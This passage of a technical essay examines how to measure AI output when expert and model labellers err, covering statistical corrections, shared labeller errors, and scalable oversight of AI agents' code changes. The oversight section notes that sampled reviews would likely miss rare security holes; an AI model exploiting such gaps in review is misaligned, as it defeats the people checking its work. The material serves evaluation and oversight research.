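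In real data, the differences can be large enough to change a finding. Chew and Williams reanalysed Wikipedia Detox, a collection of about 116,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss their work. Crowdworkers had labelled each comment, usually several times, for whether it contained a personal attack. Chew and Williams asked how strongly attacks are related to whether the writer was logged in, after allowing for the comment's length, year and page type.

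Chew and Williams set aside one group of crowdworkers as a reference panel and turned its votes into a "true" label by three rules: the majority vote, the mean share of votes for "attack", and the Dawid–Skene model, a 1979 statistical method that infers each annotator's reliability from the pattern of votes. For each version of the truth, they calculated the coefficient that a perfect study would find. They then simulated many studies in which a single coder from outside the panel labelled a random tenth of the comments, and counted how often the 95% interval contained that coefficient.

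| Rule that defines the truth | Coefficient sought | Odds of an attack when logged out, relative to logged in | Coverage of the single-coder estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene model | −1.42 | 4.1 times | 0% |
| Majority vote | −1.50 | 4.5 times | 0% |
| Mean vote | −1.10 | 3.0 times | 98% |

The single-coder estimate barely changed from row to row. Adding its reported bias to each target gives about −1.09 every time, with an interval of roughly ±0.10. Its coverage is 98% or 0% depending only on how the researcher defines the truth. It agrees with the mean vote for the same reason that one random expert did in the 60% example. A second coder didn't help because Chew and Williams broke ties at random, which keeps the average rate the same as with one coder. Their own method, which adds adjudicated labels, reached 97% to 98% coverage in every row, but only because it received labels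 made by the rule that matched that row's definition of the truth.

The labels came from crowdworkers, not experts, and the coverage figures for the majority and mean votes come from 50 simulated studies each. There is also no outside record of which comments were attacks, so nobody can say that one row of the table is correct. People who take the protocol as the target would accept all of this and ask the researcher to state the rule. That is reasonable, but a reader told only that logged-out editors make more personal attacks won't know whether the odds are three times as high or four and a half times.

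### How much the written definition matters

Annotators also need a definition of the concept they are labelling, and published definitions of the same concept can differ greatly. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, collected 25 definitions from datasets and studies, covering protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Three language models labelled the same texts under each definition, choosing between "include", "exclude" and "indeterminate". As a control, the researchers reworded some definitions without changing their rules.

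Switching to a competing definition changed more labels than rewording the same one did, for every concept and model. On average, labels differed on 2.9% to 61.0% of texts between two competing definitions, and on 1.4% to 22.2% between two wordings of the same definition. The 61.0% figure is misleading. It comes from Claude Sonnet 5's labels for fake news. The model tended to give every text the same label under a given definition, and when the researchers reran one batch of 50 texts, all 50 labels changed. Without that case, the highest figure is 53.7%, for assassination.

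The effect on the totals was even larger. Each model read the same 3,249 texts under five definitions of protest, and the share counted as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0% across models and definitions. Most of this variation came from the definitions, since the share for a single model, Gemma 4 31B, ranged from 9.1% to 68.6%. In one text, about a dozen people gathered outside a high school to ask a school board member to resign. This gathering counts as a protest under a definition that requires three participants but not under one that requires fifty. In another text, striking nurses picketed a hospital. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, included such pickets in its 2021 guidelines but left them out in 2024.

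If an evaluator needs yes/no labels, somebody also has to decide how to count indeterminate texts. Under one of the protest definitions, Gemma marked 63.2% of texts as indeterminate, often because news reports omit facts that the definition requires. Counting all the indeterminate texts as "no" gives a protest rate of 9.1%, and counting them as "yes" gives 72.3%.

The labellers were language models, so the study doesn't measure how much human experts' verdicts would change with the definition. The researchers also chose some protest and assassination texts because they were borderline, which probably increased the disagreement between definitions. Hate speech, the concept closest to the toxicity ratings used for chatbots, had the lowest disagreement, at 2.9% to 5.0%. But the models labelled no more than 3.3% of those texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could differ between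 definitions.

In one respect, these results support treating the protocol as the target. The labels followed the written rules, and for the example texts the models cited the clause that differed. A protest rate therefore depends on the definition of protest used, and its meaning is unclear unless the researcher states that definition. Mamaev and colleagues add that prediction-powered methods address errors in the labels, not the choice of definition.

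### Whether evaluators state their protocols

Other people can repeat and audit a protocol only if it is published. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people graded long passages of machine-written text. They checked each paper for 20 details that a reader would need to understand or repeat the grading, and gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief. The median paper reported 7 of the 20, and none reported all of them.

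About half the papers included their graders' guidelines. Nearly a quarter didn't give the number of graders, which can change the target under a majority rule. Around 30% explained how they resolved disagreements. Of those, 38% used majority vote, 24% used averaging and 17% had graders discuss until they reached consensus. Many of the others didn't make clear whether a three-to-two split counted as 100% or 60%.

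Some of the papers may have had no disagreements to resolve, and a team can write careful guidelines without publishing them. The survey's own coding was also imperfect. In a test, its annotators matched the lead authors on 81% of yes/no questions. Still, Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in the papers that used human grades as the standard for checking a language-model judge. For many published evaluations, then, readers can't tell what the target was, even if they agree that a protocol is enough to define it.

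### Questions that have an answer

Better reporting would fix that problem, but it would not help with questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's verdict. Suppose three mathematicians follow a published protocol and pass a proof because they all miss the same subtle gap. A second panel with the same training might well pass it too. If the panel's verdict is the target, it is correct by definition, but the proof still has a gap, and anyone who relies on it may come to believe something false.

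Chew and Williams simulated this situation for their own method, with adjudicators who were wrong on about 5% of items and three times as often on one kind of item as on the other. The true coefficient was 1, and the estimate was too low by 0.13 on average. Coverage of the true value dropped from 94% to 78%. The estimate was still valid for its target, which was defined by the labels these adjudicators would give.

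Defenders of the view can say that it applies only to subjective properties, but many ordinary grading tasks mix subjective and factual questions. A warm, clear reply that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is unhelpful even if every grader likes it. Although trained reviewers' interpretation of a policy may define what counts as rude, whether a reply contains medical misinformation depends on medical facts. An evaluator could split such a task, using the protocol's result as the standard for tone and treating the factual part as something graders can get wrong.

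Another reply is to define the target as the verdict that experts would reach with unlimited time and every relevant fact. For proofs, that verdict would presumably be very close to the truth. But no evaluator can collect such verdicts for an anchor. Real experts' labels would differ from them by some unknown amount, so the evaluator would again have to work out how often the experts are wrong.

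## Expert error as something that can be modelled

Statisticians have long tried to estimate how often experts are wrong. This work assumes that an answer is correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone says about it, and it treats an expert as an imperfect instrument for finding out which. A statistician who can estimate the experts' error rates can remove their effect on the average.

With known rates this takes one line of algebra. Experts who approve a share s of correct answers and reject a share c of wrong ones have an approval rate of $\bar{E} = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$. Solving for the true share of correct answers gives

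$$\theta = \frac{\bar{E} - (1 - c)}{s + c - 1}$$

The experts in the earlier example approved 85% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their approval rate settled at 79.5%. The formula turns this into (0.795 − 0.30) / 0.55 = 90%, the system's true accuracy. But the result is sensitive to the rates used. An evaluator who believed that these experts approve 90% of correct answers would get 82.5%. The hard part is learning s and c without a list of the correct answers.

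### Error rates without an answer key

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate annotators' error rates from their votes alone in 1979. Their procedure can start by taking the majority vote as the provisional answer for each item. It estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their votes with these answers, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing.

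The votes contain this information because, if annotators' errors are unrelated, their agreement depends only on how accurate they are. Suppose annotator 1 is right with probability $a_1$ and annotator 2 with probability $a_2$, on correct and wrong answers alike. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $g_{12}$ satisfies

$$g_{12} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2), \qquad 2g_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

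Write r for 2a − 1. Two annotators provide only the product $r_1 r_2$, which can't show which of them is better. Three annotators provide three products, and

$$r_1^2 = \frac{(r_1 r_2)(r_1 r_3)}{r_2 r_3}$$

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $r_1^2$ = 0.64, and annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two. The same agreement rates also fit a second solution, in which the annotators are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Ruling it out requires assuming that annotators are right more often than not.

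S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough if they assess two groups with different shares of positive cases. Suppose two experts grade one batch of answers from a weak system and another from a strong one. In each batch, the evaluator can count how often both approve, only the first approves, and only the second approves. This gives six frequencies for six unknowns: s and c for each expert, and the share of correct answers in each batch. The frequencies determine the unknowns if the experts' errors are unrelated and their error rates are the same in both batches. In the earlier comparison between a terse system and one that explained itself, the experts' error rates differed between the two systems, so this method would have failed. Walter and Irwig (1988) reviewed such methods in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* and also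 wrote that they work "under certain conditions".

Epidemiologists use the term "alloyed gold standard" for a reference measurement that is better than the everyday one but still flawed (Wacholder, Armstrong and Hartge, 1993). *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"* (Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott, 1997) discusses doubts about whether researchers can use such a standard to validly correct risk estimates. For example, researchers might check a diet questionnaire against food diaries, which also contain errors. If people who forget snacks on the questionnaire also leave them out of the diary, the two records agree too closely, so the questionnaire looks more accurate than it is and the correction is too small.

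*Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy Using a "Fuzzy Gold Standard"*, a simulation study of medical tests, found the same pattern. It also gives two methods to correct the opposite problem, in which a reference's unrelated errors make a test look worse than it is.

### Adding a more careful tier of labels

Chew and Williams deal with flawed experts by having adjudicators review some of their work. Every item has a judge label. A random sample of items also has labels from ordinary annotators, and a random subset of that sample has an adjudicated label, A, as well. Labelling teams often work this way already, including those that assess outcomes in clinical trials.

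The earlier worked case shows the idea. A judge labelled 10,000 answers and experts labelled 200, which gave a corrected estimate of 69%. Suppose adjudicators re-examine a random 50 of the 200 and overturn five approvals and two rejections. On those 50 answers, their approval rate is 3/50, or six points, below the experts', so the new estimate is 63%. As a formula, with k adjudicated items:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean}(J \text{ over } N) + \text{mean}(E - J \text{ over } n) + \text{mean}(A - E \text{ over } k)$$

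On average over the random draws, this equals $\bar{J} + (\bar{E} - \bar{J}) + (\bar{A} - \bar{E}) = \bar{A}$. The experts' labels now cancel out just as the judge's do, so even an error that all the experts share causes no bias, provided the adjudicators don't make it too. The estimate is less precise, though, because the last term depends on only 50 labels, which widens the interval from about 5 points on either side to about 10.

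Chew and Williams replace J with a prediction of the adjudicated verdict based on the judge's score and the item's features. They replace E with a prediction that also uses the annotators' votes. The "inner" correction compares this second prediction with the adjudicated labels to produce improved labels for the anchor, and the "outer" correction uses those labels to correct the judge. They fit the model for each item on other items so that the predictions don't look more accurate than they are. A poor model widens the interval but doesn't change the target, because the predictions cancel in the same way.

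Adjudicators can concentrate on items where annotators disagree, using the same weighting as for an anchor that favours long answers. But every item where annotators agree must still have some chance of being adjudicated, because they may share an error that a team adjudicating only disagreements would never find.

To test the method, Chew and Williams simulated 1,000 studies of 50,000 items in each of three scenarios. Two coders labelled a random tenth of the items, and adjudicators who were always right ruled on a quarter of those labelled items, or a tenth of them in the hardest scenario. Some items were difficult for everyone, so the coders tended to err on the same items. The target was a regression slope, which describes how strongly a property varies with some feature of the items. An evaluator might use one to find out whether longer answers are more often correct. The true slope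 was 1.

Methods that treated noisy labels as correct underestimated this slope by 0.41 to 0.85 on average, and none of their 95% intervals contained it. These methods included the standard correction with the coders' majority vote as its anchor. With the adjudicated cases, the bias nearly disappeared, and the intervals contained the slope 94% to 96% of the time.

The majority-vote anchor did much better at estimating the simple average than the slope. Its bias for the average was under one percentage point in every scenario, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections nearly balanced. A slope depends on differences between items, and labelling errors shrink those differences, as they did in the comparison between two systems, even when the errors cancel in the total. Coverage for the average was still only 82%, 57% and 43% in the three scenarios, probably because the intervals didn't account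 for some runs drawing more lenient coders than others.

Using only the adjudicated labels also gave correct coverage. Compared with this approach, the nested method reduced the typical error by about 17% in the easiest scenario, 10% in the middle one and 1% in the hardest, where the coders' votes barely helped predict the adjudicated verdict.

All of this assumes that adjudicators are right. In the earlier simulation where they were wrong on 5% of items, their errors were more common at high values of the feature whose slope Chew and Williams were estimating. Coverage fell to 78%, and using the adjudicated labels alone raised it only to 79%. The intervals were about as wide as with perfect adjudicators (0.472 against 0.467), so the researcher could not have detected the problem from the output.

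The method therefore replaces the assumption E = T with A = T. This is an improvement if adjudicators make fewer or less systematic mistakes than ordinary experts. But we can't tell from the adjudicated labels whether they do, and checking those labels would require another tier.

### Three imperfect labellers and no gold standard

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method that needs no trusted tier of labels. Egami also led the 2023 work on design-based supervised learning, which does require one. The newer method takes three or more imperfect labels per item, from people or language models, and assumes that the labels' errors are independent of one another, given the item's true label and observed features.

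Using features of the texts allows a weaker assumption about errors than the Dawid–Skene model makes. If long documents are hard for every labeller, errors will cluster on them, and the Dawid–Skene model will overestimate the labellers' accuracy. Egami and Shin estimate error rates that can differ from one kind of text to another, so the errors need only be unrelated among texts with similar features. The features can include length, language, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's content.

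With three labellers, there are eight possible patterns of yes and no. Their frequencies add up to 100%, so only seven can vary independently. The seven unknowns are the share of items with the property and two error rates for each labeller. A 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal implies that only one set of values fits the frequencies, apart from a mirror image in which yes and no swap meanings. Egami and Shin exclude the mirror image by assuming that at least one labeller says yes more often when the truth is yes than when it is no.

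They then convert each label X into a number that is right on average. If a labeller says yes to a share $p_1$ of true cases and $p_0$ of false ones, the converted label is

$$M = \frac{X - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

For the experts with rates of 85% and 30%, a yes becomes 1.27 and a no becomes −0.55. Neither number means much for a single answer, but the average is about 1 over many correct answers (0.85 × 1.27 − 0.15 × 0.55) and about 0 over many wrong ones.

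Because the estimated rates are uncertain, Egami and Shin multiply the converted labels together in pairs and triples, then take three times the average pair product minus twice the average triple product. Suppose errors in the rates make every converted label average 1.05 on correct answers instead of 1. The combination then averages 3 × 1.05² − 2 × 1.05³ = 0.992, so an error of 5% shrinks to less than 1%.

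The method was tested on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements, generated so that the labellers' errors were independent. With the three best labellers, its intervals contained the true coefficient in 94.8% of 500 runs. Intervals based on a majority vote of the same three labels contained it in 1.8%. With 15 labellers, coverage for the majority vote was still only 54%.

They also tried the new method on real labels for 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, where nobody knew whether independence held. They estimated how an accusation of wrongdoing at the prefecture level related to whether officials reported the complaint to their superiors. Expert labels for every complaint gave a coefficient of −1.04. The new method gave −0.84 using labels from three language models and no experts, while the older method gave −1.28 with 500 expert labels. When they resampled the data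 500 times, the new method's intervals contained the experts' coefficient 86% of the time, and the older method's did so 98% of the time. Intervals from regressions that treated one model's labels as correct contained it between 15% and 57% of the time.

This is a good result for a method that used no expert labels, though 86% is well short of 95%. One reason may be that two of the three models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, are from the same family, and Egami and Shin warn that such models are more likely to share errors. Another may be that the benchmark is itself a set of expert labels. If the experts miscoded some complaints, a method that recovered the truth would miss the benchmark and seem to fail.

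Egami and Shin suggest several ways to make independence more plausible. Researchers can use models from different families, vary the prompts at random, or treat a group of related models as one labeller, allowing for shared errors within the group. They can also include human annotators who haven't seen the models' labels, because people may make different mistakes from the models even if they are less accurate.

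Testing the independence assumption takes at least four labellers. With three, the seven unknowns can generally be chosen to fit the seven frequencies, so a good fit isn't evidence that the assumption holds. Four labellers produce 15 free frequencies and only nine unknowns, which leaves six frequencies to check the model against. A researcher can also repeat the analysis with different sets of three labellers and compare the results. Egami and Shin caution that passing these tests doesn't establish independence. When independence is in serious doubt, they recommend collecting some gold-standard labels, which brings back the assumption that E = T.

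### When the raters make the same mistake

A shared error can mislead a model that assumes independent errors. For comparison, suppose three raters make independent errors, each is right on 80% of yes/no items, and the true answer is yes for half the items. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, and the agreement formula correctly recovers their 80% accuracy from this figure.

Now let all three be wrong together on 15% of items and behave as before on the rest. They agree on all of that 15%, and on 68% of the other 85%, so their agreement rises to

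$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.68 = 72.8\%$$

If the errors were independent, this would mean that $(2a - 1)^2 = 0.456$ and that each rater is right 84% of the time. In fact, each is right on only 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of items. The raters' estimated accuracy has risen by four points even though they have become 12 points less accurate.

| | Independence model | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 84% | 68% |
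| Accuracy of the majority vote | 93% | 76% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 99% | 74% |

The model fits the frequencies of all eight vote patterns exactly, so the votes contain no sign of the problem. A fourth rater who shared the mistake would help only a little. The raters would then split two against two on 13.1% of items, while an independence model with the same pairwise agreement predicts 11.1%. On an anchor of 200 items, that is 26 splits instead of the predicted 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

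In this example the model still estimates the overall share of yes answers correctly, because the shared mistakes are equally common in both directions. If they are more common in one direction, that estimate is wrong too. Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, and three experts behave like the original raters except that they all approve the same 30% of the wrong answers. Their average approval rate is 62%, which is 12 points too high. The independence model fits their votes exactly, but it counts the shared approvals as evidence of correct answers. It therefore estimates that 61% of the answers are correct, which removes less than one point of the error.

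Adding features doesn't necessarily solve this. It helps when a feature such as length makes every labeller less accurate while leaving them right more often than wrong. But the doctors in the earlier example, who trained before a guideline changed, would agree perfectly while misjudging every answer about the treatment it covers. Their votes are consistent with always being right or always being wrong, and assuming that labellers are right more often than wrong would lead to the incorrect conclusion that these doctors are always right.

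Language models also share errors in practice. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies 1,000 responses, 65% of which expert adjudicators had found toxic. Three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, each labelled every response once. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses. Given each model's own miss rate, that figure would have been 4.5% if their errors were independent. All three also wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless responses, compared with the 0.3% expected under independence.

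The paper gives the frequency of every vote pattern, which is enough to solve the independence model. The fitted toxicity rate is about 51%, which is 14 points below the adjudicated rate, a gap well outside sampling error. The model also implies that GPT-4 detected 97% of toxic responses, compared with 80% by the adjudicators' labels. This version of the model omits text features, which might have accounted for some of the shared errors.

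A statistical model that fits the labels may still classify the items wrongly. It divides the items into two groups within which the labels are unrelated. If all three labelling models mostly react to swear words, the groups may be responses with and without swear words, and the evaluator would report the share that contain swearing as the share that are toxic.

### Bounds that allow for shared errors

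Chen and colleagues drop the independence assumption. Without further assumptions, the labels are compatible with every toxicity rate from 0% to 100%, because the vote patterns might be equally common among toxic and harmless responses and so provide no information about toxicity. Assuming that toxic responses get at least as many votes as harmless ones doesn't help, since equal numbers would satisfy that too. Asking the same model the same question many times doesn't help either, because it may repeat its errors.

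Minimum levels of accuracy do help. Suppose a labeller flags a share w of all responses, and is known to flag at least a share a of the toxic ones and to clear at least a share b of the harmless ones. The toxicity rate θ is highest if the labeller raised no false alarms and caught only the minimum share of toxic responses, so that w = aθ. It is lowest if the labeller caught every toxic response and also flagged as many harmless ones as the minimum allows. Together these give

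$$\frac{w + b - 1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{w}{a}$$

GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the 1,000 responses as toxic. After allowing for sampling error, Chen and colleagues put its minimum accuracy at 75.5% on toxic responses and 82.3% on harmless ones. The toxicity rate must then be between 46.8% and 74.4%, a range that includes the adjudicated 65%. The other two models were less accurate and didn't narrow the range. With only the number of votes for each response, and not which models cast them, the range would have been wider, from 31% to 79%.

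The same formula works for experts. In the example where the independence model gave 61% and the true figure was 50%, the experts approved 80% of correct answers and rejected 56% of wrong ones. If those rates are treated as minimums, the experts' 62% approval rate implies that between 32% and 78% of the answers are correct. This range contains the true figure, but it may be too wide to be useful, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't narrow it.

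Chen and colleagues calculated the minimums from the adjudicated labels of the same 1,000 responses, which is enough to illustrate the method. In practice, an evaluator would measure them on one set of items and apply them to another, and would have to assume that the labeller is no less accurate on the new set. The labels used to measure the minimums would also have to be correct.

Each of these methods replaces E = T with another assumption: that the adjudicators are right, that the labellers' errors are independent, or that their accuracy doesn't fall below some level. With enough labellers, an evaluator can use the labels to refute independence, but not to confirm it or to test the other two assumptions. To check whether adjudicators are right, or whether a labeller is as accurate as claimed, the evaluator has to compare their verdicts with better ones, which usually means paying experts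 to spend longer on each item.

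## Oversight as a shortage of expert time

If experts usually judge better when they have longer, much of the difficulty in supervising AI systems may be a shortage of expert hours. Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues for this view in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work exceeds what supervisors can readily check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, apply the term to systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Shlegeris thinks a more ordinary situation is more important, in which people could eventually understand any one of an AI system's actions, but the system takes too many for them to spend that long on each.

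The discussion under his post gives the example of an AI system that fixes a bug in a company's software. A reviewer has to decide how good the fix is and whether it adds a security hole, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix.

Suppose AI agents submit 10,000 such changes a month. A quick check takes 15 minutes and a thorough one takes 20 hours. Quick checks of everything would take 2,500 hours a month, and thorough checks would take 200,000, or about 1,250 engineers working full time. Shlegeris expects projects to settle on a budget per action, which will determine how subtle a problem reviewers can find. He therefore wants research to improve oversight per hour of human time. He also thinks much of the risk will come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a review using a project's entire budget would miss a dangerous action by one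 of these systems, though he offers no data on this.

Shlegeris doesn't discuss statistical correction, but the method suits this version of the problem well. A language-model judge can review all 10,000 changes while engineers spend 2,000 hours thoroughly checking a random 100. The corrected estimate then converges to the share of changes that would pass a thorough check. If thorough checks are nearly always right, this is close to the share that are actually sound. The estimate's precision depends almost entirely on the number of thorough checks, so 100 checks would give nearly the same precision for ten million changes as for 10,000, and the expert time needed per change falls as the volume grows.

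The estimate is still only an average, so it doesn't show which of the other 9,900 changes contain security holes. If one change in 1,000 had one, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about 90% of the time. Shlegeris points out that slow reviews also cause problems, because agents may have to wait for a verdict before they act, and training a system while it works is less effective when labels arrive late.

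### Few careful labels or many quick ones

Spending 20 hours on a label makes sense only if quick labels are wrong in a way that more of them would not fix. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

The bias here is the experts' average error, $\bar{E} - \bar{T}$, and n is the number of expert labels. Suppose the variance of E − J is 0.2, close to the figure in the earlier examples, and that quick labels have a bias of 10 percentage points and careful labels a bias of 2. If a careful label takes ten times as long as a quick one, experts can produce either 1,000 quick labels or 100 careful ones in the same time. The quick labels give a mean squared error of 0.10² + 0.2/1,000 = 0.0102, and the square root is an error of about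 10 points. The careful labels give 0.02² + 0.2/100 = 0.0024, or an error of about 5 points.

| The same budget buys | Root error with quick labels | Root error with careful labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 quick or 10 careful | 11.0 points | 14.3 points |
| 200 quick or 20 careful | 10.5 points | 10.2 points |
| 1,000 quick or 100 careful | 10.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 10,000 quick or 1,000 careful | 10.0 points | 2.4 points |

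Quick labels are better on a very small budget, where most of the error comes from chance. On larger budgets, their bias keeps their error at about 10 points. With a budget for 1,000 quick labels, they would be better only if their bias were below about 4.7 points.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider an evaluator who has a fixed number of labels and wants to know which of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes) is more accurate. The evaluator can label many items once, or label fewer items several times and take the majority vote. They prove that labelling each item once gives the best chance of picking the better classifier when the total number of labels is large enough. A computer search over nearly five billion combinations of settings gave the same result for small numbers of labels.

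Suppose one classifier leads another by ten points and each label is right 80% of the time. Random mistakes multiply the measured lead by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which reduces it to six points. A majority vote of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured lead to 7.9 points, or 1.32 times as much. But with the same total number of labels, the evaluator can cover only a third as many items, so the sampling error is √3, or about 1.73, times as large. Because the error grows more than the measured lead, the lead is harder to detect with three labels per item than with one.

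This calculation assumes that mistakes are random, while the one in the table assumes that quick labels are biased in one direction. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one most of the labeller population would choose, so they don't count errors that most labellers share. They also assume that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. When label errors favour the worse classifier strongly enough, labelling more items makes evaluators more likely to choose it, as happened with the terse system that experts underrated. Dorner and Hardt make an exception for such cases, and another for evaluators who need a precise accuracy figure more than a ranking.

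Their result also concerns repeated votes, which can't remove an error the voters share, whereas a careful label might. But the same reasoning shows that random mistakes in quick labels are seldom enough to justify a high price for careful ones. A label that costs ten times as much helps rank two close systems only if it makes the measured lead more than √10 (about 3.2) times as large. Even a perfect label does that only if the quick ones are right less than about 66% of the time.

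The same trade-off arises in training. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels. As they added more errors, getting new labels for old examples became more valuable relative to collecting new examples. Shlegeris wondered whether very capable models might learn so much from each label that developers would do best with "many fewer and much more expensive labels", and asked for research on it.

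Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, ran such a study. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of correct labels, priced at $1 each, and less reliable labels from a much smaller model, priced at $0.10. With budgets up to $64, buying only the cheap labels worked best. Between $256 and $512 a mixture worked best, and from $1,024 upwards buying only correct labels did. A 70-billion-parameter version needed fewer correct labels than the smaller one, which fits Shlegeris's suggestion, though Mallen and Belrose call this evidence weak. The tasks were standard language tests with known answers, so the prices were invented and nobody had to work hard for a correct label.

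### How many labels a judge can save

A project that relies on a few careful labels will want to use the judge to get the most precise estimate it can from them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. At best, 200 true labels with the judge's help give an estimate as precise as 400 without it, however many items the judge labels.

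This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to find. If a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge also makes 100 mistakes, the judge is most useful when it catches all 100 wrong answers and rejects 100 correct ones. Even then, half of its rejections are false alarms. If the judge rejects an unusually large share of the anchor, only about half of the excess rejections are likely to be of wrong answers.

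The plain correction formula, which counts the judge's labels at full weight, gains nothing here because the difference between the true labels and the judge's labels has a variance of 0.09, the same as the true labels alone. The adjustable version, PPI++, would give the judge's labels half weight and make each true label as informative as 1.8 true labels used alone. A judge that approved everything would be just as accurate but would save no true labels.

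In general, the gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the truth:

$$\text{value of each true label} \le \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds. That caps the value at two. The result applies to yes/no scores and to anchors in which every item has the same chance of selection, but not where judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the cap for PPI rises to 20.

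In practice, the gains were often below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The best possible factor stayed below two except when these judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two for all six chatbots on MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of replies and GPT-4 was the judge. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

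The limit weakens the argument from expert time less than it might seem to, because most of the saving comes from random sampling. In the software example, checking a random 100 changes instead of all 10,000 saves 99% of the hours, and the judge can then save at most half of the rest. Still, a project can't expect a judge of this kind to cut its need for careful reviewers tenfold.

The theorem assumes that the labels in the anchor are true. With expert labels, the apparent savings can be much larger. The copying judge from the earlier example made 400 expert labels as precise as about 3,300 without a judge, a factor of eight. Because this judge was less accurate than the system, the factor could not have been more than two with true labels. The rest of the gain came from predicting the experts' mistakes. If a judge seems weaker than the system but still saves most of the expert labels, the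 evaluator should suspect that the judge shares the experts' errors.

### Pooling what specialists know

More expert time may not be enough when a question crosses several fields and no available expert knows them all. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a way to use specialists who each know one field. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure it isn't heart disease. For a multiple-choice question with K options, each belonging to a different field, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the answer, and a no rules out one option.

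The evaluator then counts how often the system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct system always avoids it. A wrong one has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having chosen it, because the evaluator picked the specialist at random. If r is the share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

$$\theta = (K - 1)r - (K - 2)$$

With four options and r = 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Calculating it doesn't require anyone to know the answer to any of the questions. But ruling out an option gives less information than answering the question, so matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/θ rulings, where K is the number of options and θ is the system's accuracy. That is about four rulings in this example, and 71 with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time.

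Yin and colleagues tested the method on rulings they generated from known answers, so no real specialist took part. On medical licensing questions, 300 rulings per run gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy calculated from the full set of answers. On a set of mathematics questions, the average estimate was 48.4%, compared with 44.2% from the full set, and the estimates from the three runs had a standard deviation of 11 points. Combining rulings with some full answers made the estimates less variable.

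Every simulated ruling was correct, which amounts to assuming E = T for a narrower question. This assumption is more plausible for a cardiologist asked about heart disease than for one asked for a complete diagnosis. But mistakes matter more here because the formula multiplies any error in r by K − 1, so an error of one percentage point becomes three points with four options and 15 with 16. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be given such a list, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug could have come from their part.

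### Checking that reviewers understand

A careful label also requires a reviewer who understands the work, and people who approve large amounts of AI output may stop trying to understand it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report that, by the companies' own accounts, AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Like Shlegeris, they expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

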